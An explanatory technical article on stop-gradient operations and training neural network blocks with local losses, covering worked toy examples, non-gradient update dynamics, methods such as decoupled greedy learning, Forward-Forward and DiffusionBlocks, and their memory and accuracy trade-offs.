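# Stopped gradients and local losses in deep networks: what detaching a loss from earlier layers can and cannot prevent

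## What it means to stop a gradient

Stopping a gradient is a way of training one part of a neural network without letting that part's errors change another part. It affects how the network learns, but not what the network computes with its current weights. Programmers do this with a single operation, which software libraries call stop-gradient or detach. They use it to save memory, to train parts of a network in parallel, to hold a target fixed while the rest of the network learns to match it, or to keep one objective from changing what the network has learned from another.

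### How an error reaches a weight

A neural network is a chain of calculations called layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers and passes another list, its representation of the input, to the next layer. Layers nearer the input are upstream, and layers nearer the output are downstream. Each layer's calculation depends on adjustable numbers called parameters, or weights, and training adjusts them.

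The loss is a single number that measures how far the network's output is from the desired one. For each weight, the gradient gives the rate at which the loss changes as that weight increases. If the gradient on a weight is −2, raising the weight by 0.01 lowers the loss by about 0.02. Gradient descent moves every weight a small step against its gradient, so a weight with a negative gradient increases. The learning rate sets the size of the step. Training repeats this procedure on more data.

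A weight in an early layer affects the loss only through the computations that follow it. The chain rule finds the size of this effect by multiplying the effects of successive steps. For example, if raising A by one unit changes B by 2, and raising B by one unit changes C by −1, then raising A by one unit changes C by −2. If A affects C along several paths, the products for the paths are added. Backpropagation applies this rule to a whole network, starting from the loss and working back one layer at a time. PyTorch's *Autograd mechanics* explains that the software library records each operation while the network runs forward, then traces that record in reverse to compute the gradients. In end-to-end training, every layer receives gradients from the final loss in this way.

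The smallest network that shows all this has two layers with one weight each:

h = w1·x, and y = w2·h

Let x = 1, w1 = 1 and w2 = 2, so h = 1 and y = 2. The desired output is 3, and the final loss is (y − 3)²/2. The first layer also has a local loss, (h − 1.5)²/2, which pulls h towards 1.5.

The derivative of the final loss with respect to y is y − 3 = −1. Multiplying this by h gives a gradient of −1 on w2. Multiplying it by w2 gives a derivative of −2 with respect to h, and since x = 1, the gradient on w1 is also −2. The local loss adds h − 1.5 = −0.5 to the gradient on w1, so w1 receives −2.5 in total and w2 receives −1.

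### The two rules

The stop-gradient operation, written sg, returns its input unchanged in the forward pass, so sg(u) = u, and has a derivative of zero in the backward pass. *How I learned to stop worrying and love StopGrads* (Shen, Goldstein and colleagues, 2026) defines it this way, and numerical libraries such as JAX and PyTorch implement the same definition. The JAX manual shows that the derivative of x² at x = 3 is 6, but becomes 0 with the stop around x. Detaching a value in PyTorch doesn't change the number, and the result even shares memory with the original, according to PyTorch's *torch.Tensor.detach*.

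If we detach h where the second layer uses it, so that y = w2·sg(h), the values of h, y and both losses don't change. The gradient of the final loss with respect to w2 is still −1, because computing it uses h only as a value. But backpropagation now treats the derivative of y with respect to h as zero, so the final loss no longer contributes −2 to the gradient for w1. That gradient is now −0.5, from the local loss alone.

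With a learning rate of 0.1, one step without the stop raises w1 to 1.25 and w2 to 2.1, and the output rises from 2 to 2.625. With the stop, w2 still reaches 2.1, but w1 reaches only 1.05, so the output rises only to 2.205.

The final loss still depends on w1 when the gradient is stopped. Raising w1 by hand from 1 to 1.01 lowers the final loss from 0.5 to about 0.48, with or without the stop. Stopping the gradient removes this dependence only from the calculation of the update.

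Shen and colleagues make the distinction exact by giving the network two copies of its weights, one used outside the stops and one used inside them. The final loss becomes (w2·w1′·x − 3)²/2, where w1′ is the copy inside the stop. They differentiate with respect to the unprimed weights only, then set w1′ equal to w1. They call the result a semi-gradient, a term from reinforcement learning. The software treats w1′ as constant only during one gradient calculation, and at the next step w1′ takes the current value of w1.

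### A table of losses and blocks

Networks in practice have many layers and often several losses, so it helps to write down which loss trains what. A block is one or more consecutive layers that train as a unit. Put the losses in rows and the blocks in columns, and let each entry say whether that loss sends a gradient to that block. For the two-weight network, with each layer as a block, the table looks like this:

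| | Block 1 (w1) | Block 2 (w2) |
|---|---|---|
| Local loss | yes: −0.5 | no |
| Final loss | yes: −2, deleted by sg(h) | yes: −1 |

The gradient on a block is the sum of its column in the table. The entry for the local loss and w2 was empty even before detaching, because the local loss depends on h, and h does not depend on w2. At any depth, a loss produces gradients only for the blocks that contributed to it. With four blocks in a row and a loss at each, the full table has ten entries, which form a triangle. Detaching at every boundary between blocks removes six and leaves the diagonal, so each block learns only from its own loss. A table of this kind describes the gradients in methods that train layers on local losses.

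A stop blocks the gradient through only one use of a value, so a loss can still train a block unless every path from the loss back to the block passes through a stop. Many networks have skip connections, which carry a representation past a layer and add it back in later. If the output were y = w2·sg(h) + h, the stop would change the derivative of y with respect to h from w2 + 1 to 1, and the final loss would still train w1 through the second term.

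### Freezing, and training one network after the other

Detaching is different from freezing, though people new to it often confuse the two. Freezing a weight excludes it from all updates, which empties its column in the table, whereas detaching removes single entries. In the example, freezing w1 would keep it at 1 regardless of either loss, but if h is detached in the final loss, the local loss still updates w1.

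Conversely, freezing w2 does not stop the final loss from changing the first layer. A frozen weight is still a multiplier in the chain rule, so at the first step the gradient of the final loss with respect to w1 is −2, just as before. Because w2 is fixed, w1 has to make the whole correction. Its gradient shrinks as the output improves and reaches zero only at w1 = 1.5, where the output is 3.

Training two networks one after the other is closer to detaching. Suppose w1 is trained on the local loss until it settles at 1.5, and then w2 is trained with h fixed at 1.5. Again, no gradient from the final loss reaches w1, and in this small example detached training ends at the same point, w1 = 1.5 and w2 = 2. But with detaching, the two weights usually move at the same time, so early in training w2 adapts to values of h that soon change. *Decoupled Split Learning via Auxiliary Loss* (2026) describes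 earlier work as moving from training layers in sequence to training modules in parallel. Parallel training is harder to analyse. Standard proofs that gradient descent converges assume inputs drawn from a fixed distribution, but in *Decoupled Greedy Learning of CNNs for Synchronous and Asynchronous Distributed Learning* (2021) each module's inputs shift as the module before it learns, so the paper's convergence proof has to assume that the earlier module settles fast enough.

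In a large network, the two arrangements can produce different final weights, because the weights a layer ends with can depend on the inputs it received earlier in training.

### Updates without a loss behind them

If the steps are small enough, ordinary gradient descent lowers the loss, and where training stops, no small change to the weights would make a first-order improvement. Detached training does not in general guarantee this for any loss, even one that nobody has written down.

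The test compares two second derivatives. If the detached updates were the gradient of some smooth function F(w1, w2), the gradient on w1 would be the derivative of F with respect to w1, and the gradient on w2 would be its derivative with respect to w2. Differentiating the first with respect to w2 and the second with respect to w1 would then give the same mixed second derivative of F, because the order of differentiation doesn't matter.

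In the example with the stop, the gradient on w1 is w1 − 1.5. It does not contain w2, so its derivative with respect to w2 is 0. The gradient on w2 is (w1·w2 − 3)·w1, and its derivative with respect to w1 is 2·w1·w2 − 3, which is 1 at the starting weights. Because these two derivatives differ, no such F exists. Removing the stop adds the term (w1·w2 − 3)·w2 to the gradient on w1. The derivative of this term with respect to w2 is also 2·w1·w2 − 3, so the two derivatives are equal, because the updates now follow the gradient of the sum of the two losses.

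*Differentiable Game Mechanics* (2019), which treats several learners with separate losses as players in a game, allows for different learning rates by giving each player's gradient its own positive multiplier. Different rates for the two weights would not repair the mismatch here, because 0 times any positive multiplier is still 0.

The result extends beyond toy examples. Ponce, Terver and colleagues (2025), in *Dual Perspectives on Non-Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning*, applied the same test to methods in which a network learns to predict its own detached output. Under mild assumptions about the network, and for all but exceptional data, they proved that the updates are not the gradient of any smooth function, as the designers of one such method had conjectured in 2020. Balduzzi, Czarnecki and colleagues (2020), in *Smooth markets*, observe more generally that an expression containing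 a stop is not, strictly speaking, a function, and that with enough stops one can write an expression whose "gradient" is any smooth pattern of updates. So if a formula labelled "loss" in a training program contains stops, its presence alone guarantees nothing about what training will do.

Stopping a gradient can make the total loss rise even when the code is correct. If the two-weight network starts from w2 = 4 instead of 2, its output is 4, which is too high. The local loss still pushes w1 up towards 1.5, which raises the output further. After one detached step at a learning rate of 0.1, the sum of the two losses has risen from 0.625 to about 0.70. A smaller step would also raise it, but by less. *A Minimal Model of Representation Collapse* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) describes the general case, in which the stop leaves the loss landscape unchanged but changes the direction of travel across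 it, so training is no longer steepest descent on that loss.

A second consequence is that training can settle where changing w1 would still lower the total loss. In the original example both losses reach zero, but only because they happen to be compatible. Suppose we add a penalty on large values of w2 to the final loss, say 0.375·w2². Detached training now settles at w1 = 1.5 and w2 = 1.5, where the output is 2.25 and the losses sum to 1.125. Raising w1 to 1.6 would reduce the sum to about 1.03, but no gradient moves it there, because the local loss is already at its minimum and the final loss sends no gradient to w1. Weighting the two losses differently doesn't help, because with any positive weights, raising w1 slightly would still lower the weighted sum. Each weight minimises the losses whose gradients reach it, given the other weight, which game theorists would call a Nash equilibrium.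 Ponce and colleagues describe the same result in their own case, where training settles at a point that minimises the objective with respect to one set of parameters but, in general, not with respect to all of them together.

Shen and colleagues warn that updates may circle indefinitely without making progress if they are not the gradient of any loss. A purely one-way cut like the one in the example does not cause this, at least for small steps. The update to w1 does not depend on w2, so w1 descends its own loss until it settles, and then w2 descends a fixed loss of its own. Circling requires influence in both directions, as when a network learns from a detached copy of its own output.

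One-way cuts can still leave training sensitive to noise when learning rates differ. Balduzzi and colleagues built a game called "half a game", in which one player's profit depends on both players' weights and the other's depends only on its own. This is the same coupling as in the two-weight network. In a simulation with slightly noisy gradients, the game converged when both players had the same learning rate. When the independent player's learning rate was reduced to an eighth, the other player became so sensitive to the noise that it could not stay near the equilibrium. Common optimisers such as Adam can create unequal learning rates because they automatically adjust the rate for each weight.

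On the other hand, in some of the best-behaved uses of the stop, the updates are not the gradient of any loss. Examples come from flow maps, networks that learn to turn random noise into a finished image or other sample in a few steps. In *Flow Map Learning via Nongradient Vector Flow*, Goldstein, Uppal and colleagues (2026) studied a published training objective, MeanFlow, on an exactly solvable one-dimensional problem whose data had a standard deviation of 1.0. With the stop in place, the correct solution was the only stationary point. Without it, training followed a gradient but overshot the correct solution and settled at a standard deviation of about 0.41. The objective substitutes a noisy sample for an unknown average, and the stop prevents the bias that comes from differentiating through that sample. Shen and colleagues then proved, for MeanFlow and three related objectives, that the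 updates are not the gradient of any smooth function but still lead to the true flow map. Their proof assumes a model of unlimited capacity and infinitely small steps, and for the three related objectives a perfectly pretrained starting point as well, conditions that real training runs do not meet. Training can evidently reach the right solution without a loss to minimise, but no general argument guarantees that it will, so each arrangement of stops needs its own argument.

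In the two-weight example, stopping the gradient removes the final loss from the formula for w1's next step. But the final loss still depends on w1, so someone who trains twenty such networks and keeps the one with the lowest final loss is using that loss to select a value of w1, even with every stop in place. A designer who wants to shield earlier layers from a loss therefore has to consider which of its influences the stop removes and which remain.

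## How layers are trained on local losses

If a designer stops the gradient at every block boundary, only the last block learns from the final loss, so every other block needs its own. Researchers call this local learning, or greedy learning, because training adjusts each block to lower its own loss, regardless of the effect on later blocks.

### The algorithm

Moon, Zaheer and colleagues (2026), in *Greedy Local Learning for Language Model Pretraining*, write the general scheme for a network of K blocks, F_1 to F_K, with input h_0:

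h_1 = F_1(h_0), and h_k = F_k(sg[h_{k−1}]) for k = 2, …, K

Each block except the last also feeds an auxiliary head g_k, a small network that turns h_k into a prediction. The local loss L_k scores that prediction. The last block keeps the network's real output layer and its ordinary loss. For each batch of data, block k goes through four steps:

1. It computes h_k from the detached output of the block before.
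2. The head g_k makes its prediction, which gives L_k.
3. Backpropagation carries L_k back through g_k and F_k, stops there, and updates both.
4. The next block receives h_k, again detached.

A program can also add up all the losses and call backpropagation once, because the stops ensure that F_k and g_k still get their gradient from L_k alone, as in the diagonal table of losses and blocks described earlier. After training, the designer discards the heads, and the network runs the same way as one trained end to end. With K = 1, the scheme is end-to-end training.

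### Why people want it

Local losses are most often used to save memory. When backpropagation starts from the output, the program has to keep each layer's activations until the backward pass reaches that layer. With local losses, it can discard the activations of a block of layers once it has updated that block. In *Decoupled Greedy Learning of CNNs*, Belilovsky, Eickenberg and Oyallon (2019) split the image classifier ResNet-152 into two blocks and fitted 38% more images on a 16 GB graphics card than end-to-end training allowed.

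Local losses also reduce waiting. In end-to-end training, a layer can't update until the forward pass has gone through every later layer and the gradient has come back. A block with its own loss can update while later blocks are still processing the same data. Belilovsky and colleagues point out that methods that remove only the wait for the returning gradient still need time proportional to the network's depth, even with one machine per layer. If layers also don't have to wait for the later layers' forward pass, the time per step could ideally fall to about that of a single layer.

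A block still needs input from its predecessor. Belilovsky and colleagues relaxed this requirement too by letting each block reuse its predecessor's older outputs from a buffer. In a five-layer network, accuracy was unaffected until one layer ran about 1.2 times slower than the others, and dropped only slightly when that layer was twice as slow.

When the blocks sit on different machines, end-to-end training sends activations forward and equally large gradients back across each boundary, while local training sends only the activations. In the 400M-parameter language model of Moon and colleagues, this reduces traffic at each boundary from 4 KiB per token to 2 KiB. This reduction matters most to people who want to train one model across many weakly connected machines. Gradients are also harder to compress than activations, because errors accumulate.

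A newer reason to use local losses comes from analogue chips, which store weights as the electrical conductance of memory cells and multiply by them in place. These chips run a network forward efficiently, but backpropagation requires them to read their arrays in reverse with high precision, and errors in writing the weights compound across layers. Dupuis, Renaudineau and colleagues (2026), in *Local learning with imperfect analog synapses*, simulated training using the measured behaviour of about 2,500 memory cells. On one type, phase-change memory, their local rule matched the accuracy of backpropagation with 59 times fewer programming pulses. They add that locality alone doesn't make training robust to noisy cells, and that the choice of local loss also matters.

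An older motive for training layers on local losses is biological. *Putting An End to End-to-End* (Löwe, O'Connor and Veeling, 2019) argues that the brain appears to learn mostly from local information, without propagating errors backwards from a global objective. Block-wise training is only partly local in this sense. The paper's image experiments divided a ResNet-50 into three blocks, and each block still used backpropagation internally.

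### One block at a time, or all at once

The simplest schedule trains the first block until it converges, freezes it, and trains the next block on its outputs. *Greedy Layerwise Learning Can Scale to ImageNet* (2018) applied this schedule to 1.2 million photographs, a scale at which many alternatives to backpropagation fail.

Training the blocks one after another saves the most memory. Löwe and colleagues measured 7.7 GB for an end-to-end version of their method and 7.0 GB for three blocks training together on one GPU, so stopping the gradients saved little by itself in that case. Training only the first block took 2.5 GB. The program can store that block's outputs as a dataset for the next one, so the memory required no longer depends on the network's depth.

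The alternative is to train all blocks at once, each on whatever its predecessor currently produces. Belilovsky and colleagues compared the two schedules on a six-layer network, giving every layer 50 passes through the data. Training the layers in sequence takes 300 passes, while training them together takes 50. The fourth layer's inputs kept changing in the simultaneous run, but it quickly caught up with its counterpart in the sequential run and sometimes did better on new images. Löwe and colleagues reached 81.9% accuracy with simultaneous training and 79.8% with sequential training. Their later blocks overfitted more when trained on inputs from fully trained blocks, and the tentative explanation is that noisy early inputs act as a regulariser.

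There is some theoretical reason to worry about the changing inputs. In *The Price of Locality*, Wu, Liu and Chen (2026) studied layers that train simultaneously on one kind of local loss, under assumptions that hold most plausibly for very wide networks near their starting weights. They proved that the layers' average loss falls quickly towards its optimum, but their guarantee includes a leftover error because each layer's update shifts the inputs of the next. The guarantee is only an upper bound, so the leftover error may be an artefact of the proof. Their experiments do show a plateau, but they don't settle whether the error is real. In the two comparisons above, the changing inputs did no visible harm.

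### Predicting the label or the next token

What a block passes on depends more on the choice of loss than on the schedule. The most direct choice is to give every block the same task as the whole network. In decoupled greedy learning, the method of Belilovsky and colleagues, each block receives the previous block's detached representation, and its head predicts the image's label. The loss is the cross-entropy, −ln p, where p is the probability that the head assigns to the correct label. If p is 0.25, the loss is about 1.39.

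This loss rewards changes that make the label easier for that particular head to predict, so the head's design matters. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images in ten classes, a convolutional head gave 92.2% accuracy but needed twice the computation of the largest block. Belilovsky and colleagues then tried a head that first averages the representation down to a 2×2 grid. It reached 90.6% with 0.7% of the largest block's computation. A version that averages in stages reached 91.2% with 4% of that block's computation.

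In a language model, the natural equivalent is to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) at every position. Moon and colleagues tested two heads that do this. One is a small feed-forward network followed by a projection onto the vocabulary, which produces a score for every possible token. The other adds a full Transformer layer before the feed-forward network, so it can also combine information from different positions. In some runs, they also trained heads to predict the token after next, either at the first block only or at every block before the last.

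A block has no reason to keep information that doesn't help its own head with the prediction, even if a deeper network could have used it. But it has no reason to remove that information either. Lyu, Wu and Du (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Greedy Layer-wise Training for Traffic Sign Recognition*, complain that layers trained on labels carry along redundant detail from the input. They add a penalty on the entropy H of the representation, roughly the amount of information it contains, which gives a local loss of

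L_k = cross-entropy(g_k(h_k), y) + β·H(h_k)

where y is the label and β sets the strength of the penalty. With this term a block does have a reason to discard what its head doesn't need. Other researchers have the opposite worry, that blocks already discard too much of what later blocks need.

### Picking out a neighbouring patch

Greedy InfoMax, the method of Löwe and colleagues, needs no labels. They cut each image into a 7×7 grid of overlapping patches. A block receives the detached encodings of the patches from the block before and turns each into a new encoding z_t. Starting from the encoding of one patch, it then has to pick out the encoding of a patch k rows further down from a set X that also contains encodings of random patches. A learned matrix W_k scores each candidate:

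f_k(z_j, z_t) = exp(z_jᵀ W_k z_t)

The loss, called InfoNCE, is the cross-entropy of choosing the right candidate, summed over the distances k and averaged over the data:

L = −Σ_k E[ ln( f_k(z_{t+k}, z_t) / Σ_{z_j in X} f_k(z_j, z_t) ) ]

The matrices W_k serve as an auxiliary head, and the designer discards them after training. Löwe and colleagues used 16 random patches alongside the right one, so a block that guesses uniformly has a loss of ln 17, or about 2.83 nats, for each distance. A block that always gives the right patch nearly all the probability has a loss close to zero.

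The loss rewards information that nearby patches share and random patches don't, such as the object or lighting in a picture, or perhaps the speaker's identity in speech. For a given distance between patches, ln 17 minus the loss is a lower bound on the mutual information between the two encodings, which is how much one reveals about the other. Since the loss can't go below zero, this bound can't exceed 2.83 nats, however much the patches have in common.

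Löwe and colleagues describe each block as preserving as much as possible of the information in its input, but the loss rewards preserving information only when it helps to predict neighbouring patches. A texture that appears in a single patch doesn't help with this prediction, and features common to every image don't help to tell candidates apart. The loss also doesn't specify which shared information to use. In language models, Moon and colleagues found that blocks could identify the right candidate by much easier means than predicting the text.

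### Forward-Forward

Geoffrey Hinton's 2022 Forward-Forward algorithm needs no auxiliary head. Each layer's goodness is a single number, usually the sum of its squared activations. Training raises the goodness for genuine examples (positive data) and lowers it for corrupted ones (negative data). The algorithm is named for its two forward passes, one for each kind of data, which replace the usual forward and backward passes.

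*On Advancements of the Forward-Forward Algorithm* (2025) explains that to train a classifier, one writes the label into the first pixels of the image. A positive example carries the correct label and a negative example a wrong one. *The Trifecta* (2023) describes an unsupervised form, in which the original data are positive examples and altered versions are negative ones.

A layer compares its goodness with a threshold θ and treats σ(G − θ) as the probability that the example is positive, where σ(a) = 1/(1 + e^(−a)). Its loss for one positive and one negative example is

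L = ln(1 + exp(θ − G_pos)) + ln(1 + exp(G_neg − θ))

Suppose a layer has two activations, 1 and 2, and a threshold of 2. Its goodness is 1² + 2² = 5, so it gives a probability of σ(5 − 2), about 0.95, that the example is positive. The example adds about 0.05 to the loss if it is positive and about 3.05 if it is negative, in which case the gradient pushes the activations down.

The layer scales its activation vector to a fixed length before passing it on. Otherwise, as *Forward Learning of Graph Neural Networks* (2024) notes, the next layer could tell positive from negative data from the vector's length alone. In the example, with a length of 1, the next layer receives 0.45 and 0.89. Scaling preserves the ratio between the two activations but removes the information about their goodness.

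To classify a new image, the program writes each possible label into the image in turn, runs the network, and adds up the goodness of the layers. It then picks the label with the highest total. With ten classes, this takes ten passes. Training, however, uses little memory because no activations have to be stored between passes, as *Adaptive Multi-Scale Goodness Aggregation for Forward-Forward Learning* (2026) explains.

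Because the two kinds of data differ only in the label, the loss favors keeping an image feature only if it helps show whether the label fits. The training signal is also narrower than in decoupled greedy learning. Wu and colleagues point out that a layer here learns only to separate right from wrong labels, whereas a classifier head has to distinguish all the classes.

### Reconstructing the input

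Local losses can also serve to adapt a network that has already learned a great deal. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Local Learning*, propose a method called LoPT for language models that have finished pretraining. It makes a single cut, halfway through the model. The second half learns the new task, either from example answers or by reinforcement learning. The first half receives the token embeddings h_0, the vectors that stand for the input tokens, and a small head g tries to rebuild them from the first half's output h_1. The local loss is the mean squared error of this reconstruction:

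L = mean of (g(h_1) − sg(h_0))²

The stop on h_0 rules out one cheap way to lower the loss, which would be to move the target closer to the reconstruction.

Shi and colleagues intend this loss to preserve the useful features of the lower layers, but it directly rewards only an output from which the head can recover the input tokens. A first half that did little more than copy its input could score well, even if it lost what pretraining taught it about grammar or about how a word's meaning depends on its context. If those features survive, it is probably because the weights start out with them and the loss gives little pressure to change them. The method also depends on pretraining because a network with random weights has random embeddings, as Moon and colleagues note, so rebuilding them would teach the first half nothing about language.

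Performance fell severely when Shi and colleagues instead trained the first half on a harder local task, predicting the next token, although the same kind of loss is the standard choice for training blocks from scratch.

Many language models use one matrix both to embed the input tokens and to score the output tokens. The task loss would then reach the embeddings through the output layer, even with a stopped gradient in the middle of the network, so LoPT treats the two uses as separate sets of weights. LoPT also updates the first half of the network, runs it again, and passes the new detached output to the second half. The second half therefore never trains on outdated inputs, and the two halves don't need their activations in memory at the same time. This order requires a second forward pass through the first half.

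### Removing noise from the answer

In all the methods so far, each block trains on the output of the block before it. *DiffusionBlocks* (Shing, Koyama and Akiba, 2025) and *NoProp* (Li, Teh and Pascanu, 2025) remove this dependence. Both use the approach of diffusion models, image generators that learn to turn noise into a picture in many small steps, but their blocks turn noise into the correct answer instead.

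Let x be the input and y a vector that stands for the correct answer, such as a class label. During training, a block receives x together with a noisy copy of y, and learns to recover y. In DiffusionBlocks, block b has the loss

L_b = E[ w(s)·‖F_b(x, y + s·ε) − y‖² ]

where ε is random noise, s is its strength and w(s) is a weight. Each block handles its own range of noise strengths. Shing and colleagues choose the ranges so that every block gets an equal share of the training noise.

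At test time y is unknown, so the first block starts from pure noise. It predicts y from x and the noise, and the program moves the noisy vector part of the way towards that prediction. For a block that lowers the noise from strength 4 to 1, the program moves the vector three quarters of the way. The next block starts from the resulting vector.

The loss measures how accurate the guess is at each noise level. Each block passes only its current estimate of the answer to the next. It doesn't need to pass on anything about the input x, because the next block receives x directly. Li and colleagues argue that their method doesn't learn intermediate representations, because the designer fixes their form in advance. Earlier layers therefore have little to preserve for later ones.

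These methods also need no stop-gradient between blocks, because the program builds each block's training input directly from the data and leaves no path for a gradient to follow. A block doesn't have to wait for its predecessor either, which removes the last kind of waiting. In a 12-layer network with three blocks, only four layers need to store activations at any time. One drawback is that a block trains on noisy versions of the true answer but at test time works from its predecessor's estimate, which may contain errors unlike the noise it was trained on.

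The blocks are not always fully independent. In one version of NoProp, the vectors that represent the labels are trainable and appear in every block's loss, so training any block can change the target they all share. Li and colleagues train an output layer alongside the blocks to keep the vectors for different classes apart. When the label vectors are fixed, the blocks still share a target, but training does not change it.

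### Letting in something from later layers

One compromise between strict isolation and end-to-end training is to use overlapping blocks, in which neighbouring blocks share a layer. Laskin, Metz and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Parallel Training of Deep Networks with Local Updates*. In a four-layer network, for example, one loss could train layers 1 and 2, a second could train layers 2 and 3, and a third could train layers 3 and 4. Layer 2 then learns from both the first and second losses. The program keeps two copies of each shared layer and averages their updates.

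No gradient travels more than one block back, but a later loss can still affect layers further back. In the example, the last loss helps set the weights of layer 3, and the gradient from the middle loss passes through those weights to reach layer 2. Over many updates, the last loss can therefore influence layer 2 indirectly.

The other compromise still blocks gradients at the boundaries, but makes each auxiliary head resemble the layers that follow. *Scaling Supervised Local Learning with Augmented Auxiliary Networks* (Ma, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes one version, AugLocal, which builds each layer's head from a sample of the later layers, spaced evenly over the remaining depth. The layer then learns features that suit a smaller stand-in for the rest of the network, whereas an ordinary head would favour features that are easy to read off immediately. Each update takes longer, because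 the signal must pass through the whole head and back first.

Moon and colleagues describe a related method, MAN, whose heads contain a slowly updated copy of the next block's first layer. Those weights come from training on the next block's loss, so that loss affects the earlier block's gradient even though no gradient crosses the boundary between blocks. If the blocks were trained on separate machines, keeping the copies up to date would bring back some of the communication that local losses were meant to remove.

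### Memory and computing costs

The most detailed memory figures for language models come from Moon and colleagues, who used a single graphics card and four sequences of 4,096 tokens. The activations of their 400M-parameter model took 27.7 GiB in end-to-end training. When the model was split into four blocks, the largest block and its head took 12.4 GiB with the feed-forward head, a 2.2-fold reduction, and 13.4 GiB with the Transformer head. At 125M parameters the best reduction was smaller, from 14.0 to 8.6 GiB. Using four blocks reduces memory by less than a factor of four because every block needs a head that produces a score for each of the 32,000 tokens in the vocabulary.

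These figures compare a whole model on one card with a single block on another. Some of the saving therefore comes from splitting the model up, which ordinary pipeline training also does by spreading the layers over several machines. Only the rest comes from the local losses.

The heads also add computation during training. Moon and colleagues calculated how much, as a share of the cost of end-to-end training on the same number of tokens, for a model in four blocks:

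| Heads on the first three blocks | 125M parameters | 400M parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward | 57% | 27% |
| Transformer | 78% | 39% |
| Transformer, first one also predicts the token after next | 97% | 48% |
| All three also predict the token after next | 136% | 66% |

Most of this computation is the projection onto the vocabulary. In the 400M-parameter model, a representation has 1,024 numbers, so projecting it onto 32,000 tokens takes about 33 million weights. At six operations per weight, each head needs 0.2 billion operations per token, or 7% of the computation for training the whole model. Predicting a second token means running the projection twice. In the smaller model, a Transformer head takes more computation than the three-layer block it trains.

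The relative overhead roughly halves from the smaller model to the larger one because the vocabulary stays the same size while the rest of the model grows. It should keep falling in bigger models as long as the vocabulary and the number of blocks don't grow too. Image classifiers have far fewer classes than a language model has tokens in its vocabulary, which helps explain how Belilovsky and colleagues could limit each head to a few per cent of a block's compute.

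Local training can take less time despite needing more computation if the blocks run in parallel. For image classifiers on ImageNet, Laskin and colleagues measured 8 to 41% higher throughput than pipelined backpropagation, with the heads included. On a language model with 6M parameters, local training reached an easy loss target with about a quarter of the sequential computation. It reached harder targets with about half, but only when the blocks overlapped. Moon and colleagues didn't measure speed, so it's unclear from their study whether local training saves time despite the extra computation at 125M or 400M parameters.

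## What earlier layers fail to learn without later losses

Networks trained on local losses usually perform worse than networks trained end to end, and stopping gradients at more points tends to widen the difference. Researchers have two main explanations. One is that a block discards information that its own loss doesn't need but a later block could have used. The other is that a block learns slightly wrong features, which gradients from later layers would have corrected.

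### Information lost in the early blocks

Wang, Ni and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Locally Supervised Learning*, trained a ResNet-32 on CIFAR-10. Each locally trained block had a head that averaged the representation over the image and applied one linear layer to predict the label. The test error was 7.4% with end-to-end training, 10.3% with two blocks, 16.1% with four and 24.6% with sixteen.

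They then froze the finished networks and trained a new linear classifier on the output of every layer. The first block of a locally trained network produced much better features for linear classification than the same layers of the end-to-end network, but its later blocks hardly improved on them. The end-to-end network's features kept improving with depth, most of all in its later layers, and were better by the end.

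Early features can therefore make the label easy to predict and still be a poor input for later layers. To find out why, Wang and colleagues estimated the mutual information between each layer's representation h and the input x, written I(h, x), and between h and the label y, written I(h, y). Neither can be computed directly, so they used proxies. For I(h, x), they trained a small decoder to reconstruct the image from h and measured how well it did. For I(h, y), they trained a new ResNet-32 on h and used its test accuracy.

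In the end-to-end network, measured information about the label stayed level across the layers, while information about the input fell gradually as the network discarded detail irrelevant to the label. In the locally trained networks, both measures dropped sharply within the first few blocks. Later blocks cannot recover the lost information because they receive only the previous block's output, so I(h_{k+1}, y) can't exceed I(h_k, y).

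A small example shows how a local loss can cause this. Suppose an image has three yes-or-no features, a, b and c. The label is "yes" when exactly one of a and b is present, and c agrees with the label 80% of the time. The first block can pass on two features but is too shallow to combine them, and its head can only add up weighted features. The head's best cross-entropy is 0.50 if it receives c, but ln 2, or 0.69, if it receives a and b, which is no better than guessing. Training on the local loss therefore leads the block to pass on c and drop at least one of a and b, so no later block can be right more than 80% of the time. If the block had passed on a and b, a later layer could have combined them and classified every image correctly.

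Wang and colleagues tested their explanation on artificial images, each with a handwritten digit pasted at one of 64 positions on a photograph. They trained separate networks to recognise the digit, its position or the background. End-to-end networks kept the information relevant to their task through all their layers, while networks trained in four blocks usually kept less of it. Wang and colleagues suspect that early layers in end-to-end training preserve the relevant information by also keeping much that is irrelevant, which makes their features look worse in the short run.

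Both measurements depend on what a decoder or classifier extracts in a limited amount of training, so a block that scrambled the image without losing any information would also score low. The difference between scrambled and lost information may not matter much for later blocks, because they also have to learn to extract what they use. But the experiments show only that information about the label became harder to use, not how much of it was lost.

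### Rewarding a block for keeping the input

If early blocks discard too much, an obvious remedy is to reward them for keeping more. Wang and colleagues gave each block a second small network, a decoder that tries to rebuild the original image, and trained the block on

L_k = λ1·R(x | h_k) + λ2·cross-entropy(g_k(h_k), y)

where R is the decoder's reconstruction error, g_k is the head that predicts the label, and λ1 and λ2 are weights.

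They derived this loss from an idealised goal, which is to keep as much information about the input as possible while discarding what is irrelevant to the label, such as the weather in a photograph of a car. Let r be the irrelevant variable about which h reveals most. The ideal loss is then −I(h, x) + β·I(h, r), where β sets how strongly to penalise irrelevant information. Nobody can measure I(h, r) in practice, but there is an upper bound on it. The block computes h from x, so h can't reveal more about y and r together than it reveals about x. And because y and r are independent, h reveals at least I(h, y) + I(h, r) about the two together. It follows that

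I(h, r) ≤ I(h, x) − I(h, y)

Putting this bound into the ideal loss gives −(1 − β)·I(h, x) − β·I(h, y). The reconstruction error stands in for the first term and the cross-entropy for the second.

Setting λ1 to zero turns this method into decoupled greedy learning, so the effect of the reconstruction term is easy to isolate. The ResNet-32 had these test errors on CIFAR-10, against 7.4% for end-to-end training:

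| Local training | 2 blocks | 4 blocks | 8 blocks | 16 blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear head | 10.3% | 16.1% | 21.2% | 24.6% |
| Convolutional head | 8.7% | 11.5% | 14.2% | 16.2% |
| Convolutional head and reconstruction | 8.1% | 8.6% | 11.4% | 14.2% |

With four blocks, the better head removed 4.6 points of the 8.7-point gap, and the reconstruction term removed another 2.8. With sixteen blocks, the reconstruction term removed only 2.0 points of the 17.2-point gap. The head's large effect is compatible with information loss, because more of a block's features can help reduce its loss when the head can combine them. Added computation explains little of the improvement. When Wang and colleagues made a ResNet-110 deeper so that training with linear heads took as much computation as their own method, its error with sixteen blocks fell only from 18.9% to 17.4%.

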